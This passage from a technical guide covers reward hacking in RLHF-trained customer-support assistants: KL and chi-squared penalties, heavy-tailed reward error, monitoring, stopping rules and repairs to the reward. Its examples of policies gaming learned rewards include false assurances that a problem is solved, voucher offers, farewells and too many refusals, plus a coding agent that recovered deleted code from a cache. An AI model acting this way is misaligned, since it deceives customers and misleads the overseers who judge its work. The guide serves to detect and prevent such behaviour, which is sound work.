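| 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 nats | 10,000 |

The gain stays at about 1.5 while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With a larger target share, the policy could make the gain arbitrarily large and still keep the divergence tiny. In the last row, 9,999 customers in 10,000 get the same service as before, and if the extreme scores are errors, the remaining customer gets no benefit either. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

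With light tails, such gains require a larger KL divergence. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), raising the average by 1.5 would require at least 0.58 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They concede that independence seems not to hold in practice. It fails in the double-charge example, where the overestimated reply is the one that does harm.

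#### What real reward models look like

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat with the larger one. The scores for Llama's texts were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as were the smaller model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens were light-tailed, but a chat assistant does not write random tokens. The error in a light-tailed score is not necessarily light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues think it probably is.

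A company can prevent a policy from gaining unlimited reward by bounding the score of each reply. If the learned reward is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, no reply can score above 1, so the average can never rise by more than 1. Kwa and colleagues show that if only the average is bounded, the policy can still get nearly all of the available reward from rare extreme replies.

The risk is more serious for rewards based on counts or sums of money. Most customers might write a few lines while a handful write thousands of words, so a reward for the number of words they type, like the one Jaques and colleagues used, could have a much heavier tail than a predicted vote. Even then, PPO can only reinforce an extreme reply after sampling it, so it would probably not find shortcuts as rare as those in the last rows of the table.

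Bounding the reward does nothing to prevent ordinary reward hacking, which can occur without extreme scores. In the double-charge example, the false assurance became the dominant response with a score of only 2.

### Chi-squared divergence as an alternative

If a KL penalty is too small for certain changes, a different measure of distance might work better. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty on a policy's individual actions can be ineffective. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often two policies bring about each situation. For a support assistant, this distance would increase if a small change in wording made many more customers give up.

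Chi-squared divergence keeps the comparison of replies but weights large changes more heavily:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y) − 1

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. In the heavy-tail table, chi-squared divergence therefore rises from 9.8 to 10,000 as KL divergence falls toward zero. Raising a reply's share from 2% to 100% adds 3.9 nats of KL divergence but 49 units of chi-squared divergence.

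The difference also matters for ordinary shortcuts. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies a reply's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With a chi-squared penalty, the factor grows in a straight line:

new share = launch share × [1 + (learned reward − launch average) / (2β)]

This holds as long as no share would become negative. The next table shows the effect of both penalties on the double-charge complaints, with β chosen so that the policies end at similar distances from the launch version.

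| Penalty | KL from launch version | Solves the problem | Recites policy | Falsely assures | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.5 | 0.57 nats | 70% | 9% | 21% | 0.51 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.27 | 0.67 nats | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0.85 |

The chi-squared penalty removes the recitals before false assurances can spread. It works well here because false assurances are rare at first and their extra reward is moderate. Reducing β to 0.036 would still raise false assurances to 31%.

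Chi-squared divergence can also guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Suppose people score a sample of the launch version's replies, and their scores have a correlation c with the learned reward. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations among the launch replies, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

true gain ≥ [ learned gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²) ] / c

In the example, c is 0.61. The policy trained with the chi-squared penalty raised the learned reward by 0.99 standard deviations, at a chi-squared divergence of 0.99. The true gain must therefore be at least 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.15 points, and it is actually 0.28 points. A company could estimate c by having people score a few hundred replies, provided they judge the replies by what the company wants rather than predicting votes.

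Long replies make the chi-squared divergence hard to use. If each token of a 200-token reply becomes 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and a few such replies would dominate any estimate of the divergence. The same change adds only 9.8 to a reply's log-ratio.

The experimental evidence is limited. Xu and colleagues tested χPO, a relative of DPO based on chi-squared divergence, but had to write their own version because its code was unavailable. On summaries, χPO had a win rate of 39.2%, against 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty. On film reviews, it scored 92.8, below DPO's 95.0. These results give a company little reason to replace a KL penalty that already works.

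### Training without a KL penalty

Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. They usually train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how closely it resembles the starting model's writing, so the check stays just as reliable as the policy moves away from that model. In this setting, the penalty mostly limits improvement, as it did in the mathematics runs by Shah and colleagues. Dropping it also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every reply.

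Removing the KL penalty is not safe with a reward learned from users, because the reward's scores become less trustworthy as the policy's writing changes. Removing the penalty while keeping an ordinary learned reward can cause a collapse like the one in the summary experiment, from 25.6% to 7.2%.

Checkable rewards have loopholes too, as Cursor found when Composer 2.5 recovered deleted code from a cache file. But a developer can close such a loophole by correcting the check. A learned reward may have thousands of small errors that no one has identified, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit them.

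For some support tasks, a program can verify that an order number exists or that a refund reached the customer's account. The shop could try a weaker penalty for those tasks, but it would still have to test the assistant's other conversations, because the change could affect them.

### How closely the tests resemble customer chat

No experiment described here compared several KL penalties while using all three of PPO, real customer conversations and human judges. The table lists the studies roughly from most to least similar to a company's situation.

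| Study | Prompts or data | Judge of true quality | Trained with PPO | Compared with and without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Logged conversations | 90 people | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Dialogue prompts | A second reward model | Yes, and GRPO | No |
| Gao and colleagues | General instructions | A larger reward model | Yes | Yes, at several strengths |
| Xu and colleagues | Texts to summarise | A language model | Yes | Yes |
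| Aouad and colleagues | Prompts from a public comparison site | A larger reward model | No | No |
| Kwa and colleagues | Random tokens and Llama's texts | None | No | No |

Meta's chatbot came closer to customer chat than any of these, but Han and colleagues did not vary its KL penalty.

The claim that the KL penalty helps prevent gross failures has the broadest support. A 2019 experiment tested it with human judges and logged conversations, and a 2025 experiment tested it with PPO, an ordinary reward model and a language-model judge. In both, training without the penalty ruined the policy's writing.

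The evidence on fluent shortcuts is weaker but closer to the problem a company faces. The only human ratings come from Jaques and colleagues, whose bots drifted towards cheerfulness despite the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, which would explain the drift, since stopping early limits a shortcut without changing what the reward favours. This finding comes from one model size, and Gao and colleagues suspected that other settings might change the result, so a company that wants to rely on it should repeat the test on its own assistant.

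The evidence on clipping is weaker still. In the experiments by Wang, Gao and Xu and their colleagues, policies trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model and without a KL penalty overoptimised or collapsed, so clipping was not enough by itself. But none of these researchers varied the clipping range. The calculations on compounding steps suggest that a narrower range might have delayed the decline, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

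## Detecting reward hacking and repairing the reward

PPO clipping and KL penalties don't reliably stop fluent shortcuts, so a company that trains on customers' reactions has to check for vouchers, farewells and false assurances itself. The easiest time to start is before policy training, when the reward model exists but no policy has learned to exploit it.

### Probing the reward model

The shop can take a few hundred stored replies and write a second version of each that differs only in one suspected cue, such as a warm opening, a cheerful closing line or extra length. It then scores both versions. Since the rest of the reply stays the same, the average difference in score measures the cue's effect. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.02. A warm sentence also makes a reply longer, so the shop needs a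 third version with a neutral sentence of the same length to separate the effect of warmth from that of length.

The result gives a rough forecast of how far training will spread the cue, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(difference in reward / β). If a closing line raises the predicted chance of a thumbs-up from 0.50 to 0.58 and β is 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5. A line that the launch version uses in 1% of replies would then appear in nearly 5%.

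False assurances need a different probe. "Everything is settled" reads the same whether or not the shop has cancelled the second charge, so a reward model that receives only the conversation must give it the same score in both cases, however much data the model was trained on. The shop should keep the reply fixed and change the case record from "charge cancelled" to "no action taken". If the score doesn't fall, the reward model either doesn't receive the record or doesn't use it.

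These probes find only cues that someone suspects. To find others, the shop can have the launch version write 64 replies to each of several hundred messages, then compare the highest-scoring reply in each group with one chosen at random. Training is likely to spread phrases and actions that are more common among the highest-scoring replies. Picking the best of 64 gives a KL divergence from the launch version of at most about 3.2 nats, so the comparison previews the effects of moderate optimisation without a training run.

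A reward model's accuracy on stored comparisons is a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared an ordinary reward model with one designed to discard irrelevant features. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, the ordinary model was 73.6% accurate and the new one 73.7%. But when the researchers trained a policy on each, GPT-4 rated the new model's policy better in 58.5% of comparisons and the ordinary model's better in 13.9%.

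### What to record during training

The most important plot shows the learned reward beside an independent measure that isn't used in training. For the shop, the best such measure is how reviewers rate a sample of replies when they can see the case record. A second reward model trained on the same votes would share the first one's mistakes about vouchers.

Many companies will want a language model to do the judging. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested whether such judges choose the better reply for sound reasons. When the judges chose correctly, their stated reasons did not match human critiques in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. A judge that is right for the wrong reasons may start making mistakes when the policy's style changes. GPT-5 mini also had trouble checking the reasons.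 On 49 examples, it correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it could compare the critique with a human one. The sample is small, but the result suggests giving an automatic judge a reviewer's note or the case record.

The shop should also plot the KL divergence, the clipped share, reply length and phrase frequencies beside these two curves. It can count every phrase of up to three words in the replies that the current version and the launch version give to the same messages, then sort the phrases by how much their counts increased. This can reveal a phrase like "bye" without anyone having to guess in advance that it will matter.

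Replies should also be sorted by what they do (act on the request, ask a question, refuse, or only talk). When Composer asked needless questions, the share of its replies with edits fell. Assistants can also learn to refuse too rarely or too often. Han and colleagues found that their heart model penalised justified refusals, while Miao and colleagues list excessive caution among the common forms of reward hacking.

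#### Reading the curves together

If the learned reward and the independent measure rise together, training is probably working. If the learned reward rises while the independent measure stays flat, the policy may have exhausted the useful part of the reward, and further training adds risk without a visible benefit. If the independent measure falls, reward hacking is the most likely explanation, and the phrase and action counts may show what form it takes.

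A sudden jump in KL divergence or the clip fraction, with no rise in the learned reward, looks more like a technical fault than reward hacking, because hacking raises the learned reward. The learning rate and the KL estimator would be the first things to check.

Reply length affects other curves. Total divergence grows with it, so the shop should also plot divergence per token. Policies that Miao and colleagues trained on the ordinary reward model wrote much longer replies than those trained on the new one. If replies grow longer but reviewers find no more solved cases, the reward model probably favours length.

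#### Alarms for unfamiliar replies

Some warnings come from inside the reward model. Miao and colleagues found that the replies GPT-4 identified as hacked were outliers in their new model's internal representation, a list of numbers that the model computes for each reply. Their alarm works in four steps:

1. Compute this list for many replies by the starting model, and record the average and how the numbers vary together.
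2. For each new reply, compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the reply is from that average, given the usual variation.
3. Flag the reply if fewer than 1% of the starting model's replies should be that far away.
4. Plot the share of flagged replies.

The usual variation matters because a reply can combine ordinary values in an unusual way. Suppose two of the numbers measure apologies and warmth, which have a correlation of 0.9 in the starting model's replies. A reply 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 2.4. A reply 1.5 standard deviations above average on apologies and 1.5 below on warmth has a squared distance of 45, far past the 1% threshold of 9.2.

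In their runs, the share of flagged replies stayed low at first and then rose sharply when hacking began. The alarm depends on the new type of reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacked replies.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, count the tokens in each reply that the reward model's training data would not contain in that position. They paired new replies with the starting model's replies and used a larger reward model, in place of human judges, to determine which was better. The smaller reward model agreed with the larger one 75.9% of the time when the new replies contained no such tokens, and 58.1% when they did. In training with conventional methods, the count rose steeply as overoptimisation began.

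Both alarms detect text that is unlike earlier text. They would probably miss a voucher reply, because the launch version already wrote one in a tenth of its parcel conversations. Such shortcuts show up in the action counts instead.

#### When to stop

A limit on the learned reward is an unreliable stopping rule. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds the learned reward near a level chosen in earlier runs. The learned reward stayed near that level, but the score from the larger reward model kept changing. A fixed divergence is also unreliable. When Wang and colleagues tested dialogue prompts, the separate score peaked at 27 nats with PPO and at 45 nats with one of the alternatives, although both runs started from the same model.

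The double-charge example suggests watching specific behaviours, such as false assurances, most closely, because counting them gives an earlier warning for less work. In that example, the true value peaks at about 0.66 and later falls to 0.51. Reviewers would need to judge about 365 cases at each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. By the time the true value peaks, false assurances have already risen from 2% to 7%, and about 270 replies from each version are enough to detect that rise.

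The shop can write down its rules before the run:

- Stop if a named harmful behaviour becomes clearly more common than in the launch version, whatever the average scores are.
- Stop if the independent measure is below its earlier best at two checkpoints in a row while the learned reward has risen.
- Pause if the KL divergence or clipped share suddenly jumps, and resume once someone has found the cause.

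Requiring a significant result at two checkpoints in a row reduces false alarms. Even if nothing had changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

After stopping training because of a harmful behaviour, the shop should return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour spread. A policy that already gives false assurances in most conversations will keep producing them, so a stronger penalty would have to undo the behaviour as well as prevent it. The shop should also keep one set of cases that it never uses to choose a checkpoint, because the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints will, on average, score almost two standard errors above its true quality.

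### Checks before release

Reading replies remains the most direct check, but a random sample is weak evidence about rare harms. If reviewers read 300 random replies and find no false assurance, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The shop should also have them read targeted samples, such as replies whose learned reward has risen most since the launch version and replies in which the assistant claims to have done something.

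Tests for specific behaviours place the assistant in situations where a shortcut is available and the right response is known. For instance, the refund tool fails, a customer wrongly insists on a warranty claim, or someone types gibberish. A program can check the first case by comparing what the assistant said with what the tool returned. The company should have a test for every behaviour its rules prohibit. OpenAI lacked one for sycophancy in April 2025.

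Some of the tests should use simulated customers who would welcome a harmful reply. Suppose 2% of customers seem anxious for good news, and the assistant gives false assurances to 75% of them. This adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the rate of false assurances across all customers. But in ten test conversations with such customers, the chance of seeing no false assurance is about one in a million.

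The last check is an A/B test on outcomes that customers cannot judge when they vote. The shop could compare how many refunds reached customers' accounts within 14 days, how many parcels arrived, and how many customers wrote again about the same problem within a month. It should count outcomes for all customers who raised a problem, because counting only those who kept writing would favor a version that persuades people to give up. Han and colleagues consider long-term signals such as retention much harder to predict from a reply than hearts, so it makes sense to measure them directly. They also advise against approving a release on predicted hearts alone, because that score mainly captures a positive tone, and recommend separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

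### How many replies a comparison needs

To compare how often something happens in two versions, a common approximation for the number of replies needed from each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power).

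| Difference to detect | Needed per version |
|---|---|
| False assurances rise from 2% to 7% of replies | about 270 |
| "Bye" rises from 0.72% to 2.0% of replies | about 1,300 |
| Refunds received on time fall from 84% to 80% of cases | about 1,440 |
| A reaction rate of 0.1% rises by 28% | about 228,000 |
| A reaction rate of 0.1% rises by 9.7% | about 1.75 million |

The rates of "bye" and the two increases in reactions come from Meta's experiment. Detecting the smaller increase in hearts takes over 1,300 times as many replies as detecting the farewells that came with it. Farewells can also be counted before release, without customers, by having both versions answer 1,300 stored messages. With exactly a million prompts per version, the minimum in Meta's A/B test, the chance of detecting a 9.7% increase in hearts would have been only about 56%.

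These numbers apply to independent replies. If each customer contributes ten replies, and replies to the same customer have a correlation of 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so the farewell test needs about 1,900 replies. Testing many phrases also increases the required number. Testing 100 phrases at a 5% significance level would give about five false alarms. Lowering the level to 0.05% per phrase keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the farewell test then needs about 3,050 independent replies.

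Replies to a small group of customers must be counted separately. If 2% of customers are susceptible, the shop needs about 13,500 replies from ordinary traffic to collect 270 replies to them, assuming it can identify them. Simulated customers make these replies much easier to collect, but they may not behave like real customers.

### Repairs for scores that the data do not support

Once the shop has found a fault, it has to determine whether the reward model is scoring unfamiliar replies wrongly or correctly predicting a misleading signal. In the first case, the most direct repair is to have people judge the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did during their runs. Each round takes reviewers' time, and their judgements are more useful if they also write down their reasons. In the experiments on judges' reasons, a judge model improved more when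 it was rewarded for matching human critiques as well as verdicts than when it was rewarded only for correct verdicts.

A *reward ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models by averaging them, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, or taking the lowest. Suppose four models score the reply with a dozen apologies at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Taking the lowest score leaves that reply with little reward. If they score a false assurance at 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, even the lowest score is well above the 1 that a real solution earns, because the models learned the same mistake from the same logs. In tests by Dai and colleagues, training against ensembles of four models still led to overoptimisation. Ensembles also take more compute to train and run than a single model.

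#### Discarding irrelevant features

Miao and colleagues' reward model, InfoRM, applies the *information bottleneck* principle. It compresses each reply into a list of noisy numbers and predicts the preference from that list alone. Its training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for every nat of information in the list. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a number that averages 2 for a reply contributes 2 nats, while one that averages 0 contributes none. The model therefore stops recording length or tone unless doing so improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

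They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance they use to detect reward hacking. This lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the reward model's representations of its replies stay close to normal.

InfoRM's results depend on the task. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, InfoRM without a KL penalty was compared against an ordinary reward model with one. InfoRM won 62.1% of comparisons and lost 14.7% on requests for help, but won only 29.7% and lost 37.8% on prompts that test harmlessness. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM changed the harmlessness results to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses.

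InfoRM requires retraining the reward model but no new labels. It cannot discard a cue that predicts the labels. Customers vote for replies that offer vouchers, so information about vouchers improves the reward model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping it.

#### Staying with familiar replies

Dai and colleagues propose BSPO, which trains the policy to avoid tokens unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in that data. When the policy writes a token that the data don't support, training assigns it the lowest possible future reward. Supported tokens keep their ordinary value, whereas a KL penalty lowers the reward for any move away from the starting model, including moves that the data support well.

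With reward models of three sizes, BSPO's score from the larger model kept rising, while the scores of most other methods, including KL penalties and ensembles, eventually declined. BSPO needed negligible extra memory and computation. But it blocks good replies that are new, such as instructions for a refund procedure introduced last week, until the company adds examples. Dai and colleagues also say that BSPO assumes the reward model has learned the right preferences. False assurances already occur in the shop's logs, so BSPO would treat them as familiar.

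#### Conflicting comparisons

These repairs did less well in a later test by Wang and colleagues. Several peaked below ordinary PPO's 1.20, including two ensembles (0.94 and 1.00), BSPO (0.96) and an earlier version of InfoRM (0.87). That version lacked the distance penalty, and the test used a very small policy model. Each of the three groups ranked its own method first, and all three used models as judges. A company should treat these repairs as candidates to test on its own logs, and put equal effort into tuning each one and the unrepaired baseline.

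Companies that train directly on preference pairs with DPO can add an imitation loss. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example of three possible replies and one comparison, in which A beat B. Once B's probability is zero, the DPO loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to A or to C, a worse reply that nobody compared. Adding a loss that rewards imitating A favors A over C. But if customers preferred A because it gave them a false assurance, imitating it makes the problem worse.

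### Repairs for a signal that rewards the wrong thing

Collecting more votes won't fix the reward when customers really approve of a harmful reply, so the company has to use other information or limit the votes' influence.

Lowering the weight on the user signal is the quickest change, and Meta chose a moderate weight for this reason. It works only if another reward scores the shortcut lower. In the earlier warranty example, the primary reward favours correcting the customer, so the correction scores higher overall whenever votes make up less than 37.5% of the total weight. If the primary reward had scored both replies equally, agreement would score higher at any weight above zero. A lower weight would then only slow the spread of agreement, and it would also weaken any real improvements the votes bring.

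A *helpfulness floor*, which Han and colleagues proposed but did not test, counts the user signal only when a reply is helpful enough. Extra votes then can't make up for an unhelpful reply, as they can under a weighted sum. Bradley–Terry scores are not comparable between messages, so a single threshold would be too strict for some requests and too lenient for others. The shop could instead require each reply to score at least as high as the launch version's reply to the same message. It should apply the floor to individual replies, since a floor on the average would let good answers to easy questions offset bad answers to hard ones.

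The floor is only as reliable as the helpfulness score. If false assurances don't lower that score, replies that contain them will pass, and training may produce replies that score just above the floor.

#### Correcting the existing reward

A company that knows its reward is mostly right may prefer correcting it to learning a new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the old reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward, have judges compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and use the comparisons to update the correction.

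Where the old reward already agrees with the judges, their loss keeps the correction close to zero. Where it disagrees, the loss favours lowering the reward for the overrated behaviour over raising the reward for the preferred one. In the double-charge example, the learned rewards are 2 for a false assurance, 1 for a solution and 0 for a recital of the refund policy. Suppose the judges prefer the recital to the false assurance. Raising the recital's reward to 2.1 would match that preference, but the assistant would then recite the refund policy instead of solving the problem. Lowering the false assurance's reward to −0.5 would also match it, and would leave the solution with the highest reward.

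On four simulated control tasks, including insulin dosing and motorway traffic, this method matched or beat every alternative and usually needed fewer comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, under assumptions that include error-free judgements. But the labels came from a program with access to the true reward, and none of the tasks involved a language model. On the insulin task, continued training on the repaired reward eventually made results worse.

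The shop's judges would have to be reviewers who can see whether the second charge is still there. If customers compared the replies as they read them, they would prefer the one with the false assurance, and the correction to the reward would raise that reply's score further.

The table compares the seven repairs. Its last column matters most when choosing between them, because no repair corrects every kind of error.

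| Repair | Evidence | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgements of current replies | Better summaries with human raters, no clear gain on simpler tasks | Reviewers' time in every round | Harm that the reviewers can't see or also approve of |
| Reward ensemble | Mixed, and still overoptimised in tests by Dai and colleagues | Several reward models to train and run | Errors that all the models share |
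| Lower weight on the user signal | Meta's live test, with some farewells remaining | Smaller gains from the signal | Shortcuts that no other reward penalises |
| Helpfulness floor | Proposed by Han and colleagues, untested | A reliable helpfulness score | Harm that this score misses |
| Information-bottleneck reward model | Good on requests for help, weaker on harmlessness, poor in a later test | A new reward model | Cues that really predict approval |
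| Staying with familiar replies (BSPO) | Strong in its developers' test, poor in a later one | A second output and a cut-off to tune | Harm already common in the logs, and new good replies blocked |
| Correction from comparisons | Strong on simulated control tasks, untested on language models | Comparisons and a new policy in every round | Whatever the judges wrongly prefer |

When users approve of a harmful reply, the important repair is to get judgements from a source other than their immediate reactions, such as a reviewer with the case record, a program that checks whether the money arrived, or the same customer a month later. Reviewers' judgements can be used in the fresh labels, the helpfulness floor or the correction, and a program's check can be used directly as a reward.

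### From symptom to action

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A closing line or warm tone raises the score in paired replies | The logs contain a misleading cue | Add comparisons in which the cue appears in bad replies, retrain and probe again |
| The score stays the same when the case record changes | The reward model can't see the outcome or ignores it | Add the record to its input, with examples of false claims |
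| The learned reward rises and the independent measure stays flat | The policy has used up the useful part of the reward | Stop, and keep the earliest of the equally good checkpoints |
| The independent measure falls and replies become strange | The reward model is scoring text unlike its data | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, collect fresh judgements and strengthen the KL penalty |
| The independent measure falls but replies read normally | A fluent shortcut is spreading | Go back, find the phrase or action that grew, and correct its reward |
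| Replies grow longer without solving more cases | The reward model favours length | Retrain with comparisons of replies of equal length |
| The assistant asks or refuses more and acts less | Inaction escapes the penalty for failure | Score every request, including those without an action |
| KL divergence or the clipped share jumps while the reward does not | A technical fault or too high a learning rate | Pause and check the settings and the KL estimator |
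| A named harm rises in one group while averages look good | A minority of users rewards it | Stop, test that group separately and reward outcomes instead of approval |
| Votes rise in the A/B test, but so do unpaid refunds or repeat complaints | Users approve before they can see the harm | Withhold the release and put verified outcomes in the reward |
| Both measures rise and no named harm grows | The assistant has probably improved | Release to a small share of customers and wait for the delayed outcomes |
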